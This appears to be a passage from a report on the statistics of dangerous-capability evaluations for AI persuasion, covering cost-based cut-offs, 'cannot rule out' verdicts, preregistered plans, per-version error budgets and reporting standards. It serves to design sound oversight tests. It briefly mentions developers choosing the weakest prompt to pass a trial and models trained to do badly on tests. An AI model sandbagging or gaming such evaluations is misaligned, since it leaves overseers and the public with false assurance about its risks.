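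Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. If it means changing the mind of someone who is already listening, the 2026 contests are strong evidence and the quiet election is nearly irrelevant. Linch also counts winning attention and building relationships, and by that definition the contests left a large part of the task untested because they paid people to take part. Google's critical level depends on expected harm as well as on changed beliefs and behaviour, so a verdict under it needs evidence about both.

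An evaluator could supply it by randomly choosing who receives a first message from the model, rather than who has a conversation, and later surveying everyone in both groups, including those who never replied. The result would reflect both the model's ability to get people to engage and its ability to persuade those who do. Such a trial would need far more people than a laboratory study, for the same reason that the text-message campaign's effect would be so hard to detect.

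## Fixing the rule in advance and reporting the verdict

No trial removes all doubt about a model. Before testing, an evaluator has to decide how much doubt to accept and still clear the model, and write that decision down along with every other choice that could change the verdict.

### How much doubt to accept

An evaluator can make two mistakes: clearing a dangerous model, or putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the model is over the risk threshold. Let M be the cost of a missed danger and F the cost of a false alarm. Clearing the model has an expected cost of p × M, and adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

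p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. A ratio of 4 gives a cut-off of 20 per cent, and a ratio of 99 gives 1 per cent. The harm from a missed danger should include only what the safeguards would have prevented, so weak safeguards justify a higher cut-off.

The hierarchical Bayesian analysis gives a chance below 0.1 per cent that the invented model's average effect exceeds 10, so an evaluator using the average rule could clear the model under almost any plausible view of how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. The same analysis gives a 23 per cent chance that more than 5 per cent of topics have a true effect above 10. Under a tail rule that tolerates 5 per cent of topics above 10, clearing the model would be right only if a missed danger were less than about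 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

Nobody can measure precisely how much harm a false alarm or a missed danger would do, and a developer is badly placed to set the ratio between the two by itself. The developer bears the delays and extra monitoring that follow a false alarm, while other people bear most of the harm from a missed danger. Publishing the ratio at least lets outsiders object to it.

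At the same error rate, a pass from a small study is less reassuring than a pass from a large one. A test with a 5 per cent error rate can therefore miss a 5 per cent cut-off for the chance that a passing model is dangerous. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, with an effect exactly at the threshold, and that such a model passes the test 5 per cent of the time. If the study is large enough for safe models to pass 90 per cent of the time, about 1.4 per cent of the models that pass are dangerous. If the study is so small that safe models pass only 20 per cent of the time, the figure is 5.9 per cent, which is above the cut-off.

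### Three verdicts instead of two

With only two verdicts, "crossed" and "not crossed", an evaluator has to put every unclear result under one of them. Three verdicts, which Google's "cannot rule out" category already allows for, keep ignorance separate from both. With a cost ratio of 19, they could be:

- **Ruled out:** the probability that the model is over the threshold is below 5 per cent.
- **Reached:** the probability is above 95 per cent.
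- **Cannot rule out:** the probability is anywhere in between.

The model needs safeguards whether the verdict is "cannot rule out" or "reached". More testing could easily change "cannot rule out" but is unlikely to change "reached", so the evaluator's next step should depend on the verdict.

A study of biological attack planning shows why the third verdict, "cannot rule out", is needed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND study of uplift, meaning how much access to a model improves what people can do. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If about half the teams had the model, a 95 per cent interval would extend more than one standard deviation either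 side of the estimate, or about 28 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. "No significant uplift" correctly describes such a result, but "cannot rule out" is a more useful verdict.

In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues separated preliminary signals from confirmed findings. People with a little scientific training wrote attack plans with or without the model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans written with the model sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. Separating the two stages is sensible, but their definition of material uplift requires both statistical significance and a meaningful effect size, which favours developers who run small studies.

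If the verdict is "cannot rule out", safeguards should apply immediately, the evaluator should run a follow-up trial aimed at the main source of doubt, and the developer should commit to a date for the new verdict. Without a date, a developer that wasn't burdened by the safeguards could leave the question open indefinitely.

The follow-up also gives a dangerous model a second chance to pass, so each of the two trials should use the 2.5 per cent level, as with separate tests of beliefs and behaviour. The retest of topic J would then need about 1,460 people per group instead of 1,190.

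A safety framework requires a decision, so a description of what people found convincing could help explain the verdict but couldn't replace it. Some researchers reject such verdicts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol with volunteers, concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It recommends describing in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, partly because regulators and designers do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. This is good advice for a laboratory study with few participants, but persuasion trials can recruit thousands of people online.

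### What the plan has to fix

Even honest analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data for each claim. Of these reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect.

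The estimates agreed less well than the conclusions. Only 34 per cent were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57 per cent were within 0.2. The other 43 per cent differed by more than 0.2, which would be over 5 points in the invented trials. Persuasion trials may do better, because a randomised trial leaves analysts fewer choices than many other kinds of study.

*Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, which also had many analysts study the same data, reviews why analysts disagreed in earlier projects. Analysts in a football project interpreted the research question in four different ways. Those in a neuroscience project used different software and different corrections for multiple testing. Both problems could affect a persuasion verdict. "Is this model above 10 points?" can refer to the average or to the tail, and the choice of correction changes how many of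 the ten invented topics are significant.

A preregistered plan settles these questions before anyone sees the results. The next table shows what one might contain for a larger version of the invented evaluation.

| Choice | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Topics | A random 100 from a published list of 600, with an outside body making the draw |
| Control | A neutral chat of similar length, the same for every topic |
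| Main outcome | Rating from 0 to 100 immediately after the conversation |
| Refusals | Test without safeguards and count any remaining refusals as measured |
| Pooling | Hierarchical model with a half-normal prior on tau, scale 5 points |
| Decision rule | Clear the model only if there is less than a 5% chance that over 5% of topics exceed the threshold |
| Threshold | 10 points, with the harm that this level would make possible |
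| Stopping rule | 278 people per topic and one analysis at the end |

If each of these eight entries had just two defensible options, there would be 256 possible analyses. Choices that look technical can decide the verdict. For the original ten topics, changing the prior scale from 5 points to 1 lowers the chance that more than 5 per cent of topics exceed the threshold from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent, so the model passes.

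The stopping rule matters as much for ruling out an effect as for finding one. Suppose the evaluator analyses the data halfway through and again at the end, and clears the model if it passes either analysis at the 5 per cent level. A model exactly at the threshold then has about an 8 per cent chance of passing. Using a level of about 3 per cent for both analyses brings the total back to 5 per cent. The evaluator should also set out in the plan how to handle dropouts and when participants may be excluded.

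A plan is only useful if outsiders can check that it was made before the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They ask developers to state which ranges of results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they set those ranges before the test. They also ask developers to describe the evidence that would have changed their conclusion. Developers can register these commitments publicly or with a credible third party, such as a government institute, and may revise them later if they disclose the change.

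Registering the rule privately protects sensitive details, but the rule should be published with the verdict. OpenAI never published its "pre-registered thresholds" for GPT-4o, so readers could not check the verdict against them.

The plan should also specify the model's prompt and settings. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI agents inherit the weaknesses of research on people and sometimes make them worse, and proposes a preregistration template for them. Because these experiments are cheap and easy to scale, a researcher can run many versions and report only one. A developer could also try hundreds of prompts on simulated participants before a human trial. Using those tests to find the most persuasive prompt would be welcome, but picking the weakest would defeat the purpose of the trial.

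*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for novel claims about AI's impact, because false findings could set bad precedents in a young field. That threshold is reasonable for a research paper announcing that a model is persuasive, but in a safety plan, requiring it before raising an alarm has the same drawback as a Bonferroni correction. If the evaluator also used 0.005 to clear topics, only two of the ten (A and B) would pass, instead of seven.

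### Testing one version after another

Developers release models often, and each new version gives them another chance to pass by luck. Suppose ten successive versions are all exactly at the threshold and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing its own independent trial. The chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent.

An evaluator can allow for this by dividing the 5 per cent equally among the versions, so that each of ten versions gets 0.5 per cent. Under the average rule, with ten topics and the Hartung-Knapp method, the pooled average would have to be below about 6.4 points to pass, instead of 8.0. The invented model's 5 points would pass either way. A study would need roughly 74 per cent more data to keep the same chance of clearing a safe model.

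If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the evaluator can spend half of the remaining budget each time: 2.5 per cent on the first version, 1.25 on the second, and so on. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, but the tenth version gets only 0.005 per cent, which few affordable studies could meet. An annual budget is more practical. With five releases a year, each could have 1 per cent.

A budget makes sense if the framework is meant to guarantee that no dangerous model gets through, or if a single mistake would be irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. If each wrongly cleared model instead does its own separate harm, the harms add up, and a 5 per cent cut-off for each model already accounts for them without a budget.

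Reusing the same topics complicates the budget, because an unusually easy or difficult list affects every version. If the topics' deviations from the average stay the same from one version to the next, the errors in two versions' averages have a correlation of

tau² / (tau² + SE²)

This is also the formula for I-squared when the trials are equally precise, so the correlation is 0.25 for the invented data. With ten times as many people on the same ten topics, the correlation would be about 0.77. A topic list that made one dangerous model look safe would then probably make the next dangerous model look safe too.

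Keeping the same topics helps when comparing versions, because the deviations cancel. With ten shared topics, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 1.34 points, compared with 1.55 if each version has its own ten. A good compromise is to keep some topics for tracking progress and draw new ones for each verdict. New topics also make it harder for a developer to train a model to do badly on the test.

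Evaluators cannot run a full trial for every small update. Under its current framework, Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version only if it has meaningful new capabilities or improved performance that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Google DeepMind compares each version with the last fully assessed one, which prevents several small gains from adding up unnoticed.

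Google looks for those gains using general information, such as a model's size and benchmark scores, and may add lighter versions of its risk tests. This approach is weak because general benchmarks could miss a change in persuasiveness. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by 3.2 points on average. A short persuasion trial on a few shared topics would be a better check.

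An alert threshold can allow for progress between full assessments. If a developer expects its models to gain up to 3 points between assessments, the alert threshold should be no higher than 7. The invented model's average has about a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 7, which is at the cut-off. The developer could clear the model under the average rule but should plan a full assessment of the next version.

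### More topics or more people

The original ten topics leave the tail rule undecided because they give such a poor estimate of tau. Suppose the evaluator tests 100 topics, still with 278 people each, and the estimates again have a mean of 5 and a variance of 12. With 99 degrees of freedom, 95 per cent of chance values of Q lie between 73.4 and 128.4. The lower of these gives the upper limit for tau-squared:

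99 × 12 / 73.4 − 9 ≈ 7.2

The upper limit for tau is therefore 2.7 points, down from 5.6. With an average of 5, the upper limit on the share of topics above 10 falls from about 18 per cent to about 3 per cent. In the Bayesian model, which also allows for error in the average, the chance that this share exceeds 5 per cent falls from 23 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. The evaluator could now rule out the threshold under the tail rule, but this requires 27,800 participants.

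Splitting the same number of people across fewer topics could instead give a more precise result for each topic. The table below assumes an average of 5 and an estimated tau of 1.7 in every case.

| Topics | People per topic | Standard error of the average | Upper limit for tau | Upper limit on share above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,780 | 0.62 | 3.5 | 7.5% |
| 40 | 695 | 0.41 | 2.7 | 3.2% |
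| 100 | 278 | 0.35 | 2.7 | 3.1% |
| 200 | 139 | 0.32 | 2.8 | 3.7% |

Going from ten topics to forty helps a great deal. Beyond forty, the loss of precision on each topic roughly cancels the benefit of adding more. Since every topic needs its own materials and checks, using forty would take less work than using more and give almost the same upper limit.

The argument for 100 topics is that effects may not follow a bell curve. If the model is unusually dangerous on 3 per cent of topics, a random list of 40 has a 30 per cent chance of including none of them, compared with 5 per cent for a list of 100. Including such a topic gives the evaluator a chance to retest it, though the evaluator may still not recognise it because its estimate has a standard error of 3 points.

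A plan also needs more topics than the minimum, because the observed variance will differ from one sample to the next. About 55 topics with 278 people each would bring the upper limit on the share down to 5 per cent if the observed variance were exactly 12, but the evaluator would have only about an even chance of success. With 100 topics, the chance is about 82 per cent if the true tau is 1.7 and the true average is 5.

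### What to publish

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM's 28 reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests, but many also suit persuasion trials. Developers should identify the exact version they tested, give the uncertainty in each result, and explain how the results led to the verdict. They should also disclose serious disagreements within the team and how long the team had to interpret the results before release. Gupta and colleagues say that no model report has yet satisfied STREAM's criteria.

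STREAM covers only part of what a report on a human trial needs, and McCaslin and colleagues refer evaluators to medical standards such as CONSORT for the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds 33 guidelines for trials with people and a template for stating results. For the invented evaluation, the statement might be: "Among online participants, a conversation with the model raised agreement by an average of 5 points compared with a neutral chat, measured immediately afterwards. Claims about other groups, topics or periods need further evidence."

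The most important part of the report is a table with every topic's estimate and standard error. If topics share participants, readers also need the correlations between the errors. Researchers can easily leave out such basics. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* found eight studies in which many analysts had worked on the same data, but could use only three. One of the others reported only whether each team's results supported the hypotheses, and another gave results in standard errors without the size of the effects.

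From the ten estimates and standard errors in the invented data, a reader can recompute everything in this summary:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled average | 5.0 points (2.5 to 7.5) |
| Tau | 1.7 points (0 to 5.6) |
| Bayesian prediction interval | −0.7 to 10.7 points |
| Chance that the average exceeds 10 | below 0.1% |
| Chance that topic J exceeds 10 | 16% |
| Chance that over 5% of topics exceed 10 | 23% (1% with a prior scale of 1 point) |
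| Verdict under the planned tail rule | Cannot rule out |

Publishing the results under rival rules and priors lets readers who disagree with the plan see the verdict under the rule or prior they prefer. This is also consistent with NIST's advice, which the AI lab Future Ethics summarises as choosing an explicit statistical model, disclosing its assumptions and sometimes reporting more than one model. The planned rule still determines the official verdict, because otherwise the developer could choose among the verdicts after seeing the results.

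Some details may be too dangerous to publish. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, puts methods of analysis and main findings in the public tier but restricts detailed results to trusted networks. That restriction may be right for biological weapons, but a developer can usually publish the whole table of estimates for persuasion, replacing a topic's name with a code if naming it would show fraudsters what works. A government institute could hold the key and confirm that the coded topics match the plan.

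Readers can't check the estimates from the table alone, because the estimates depend on who the evaluator excluded and how it adjusted for starting opinions. To check them, an independent team needs each participant's anonymised data and the code. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published reports on some assessments separately from the developers. An outside team with the same freedom could rerun a persuasion analysis and publish its verdict even if it differed from the evaluator's.
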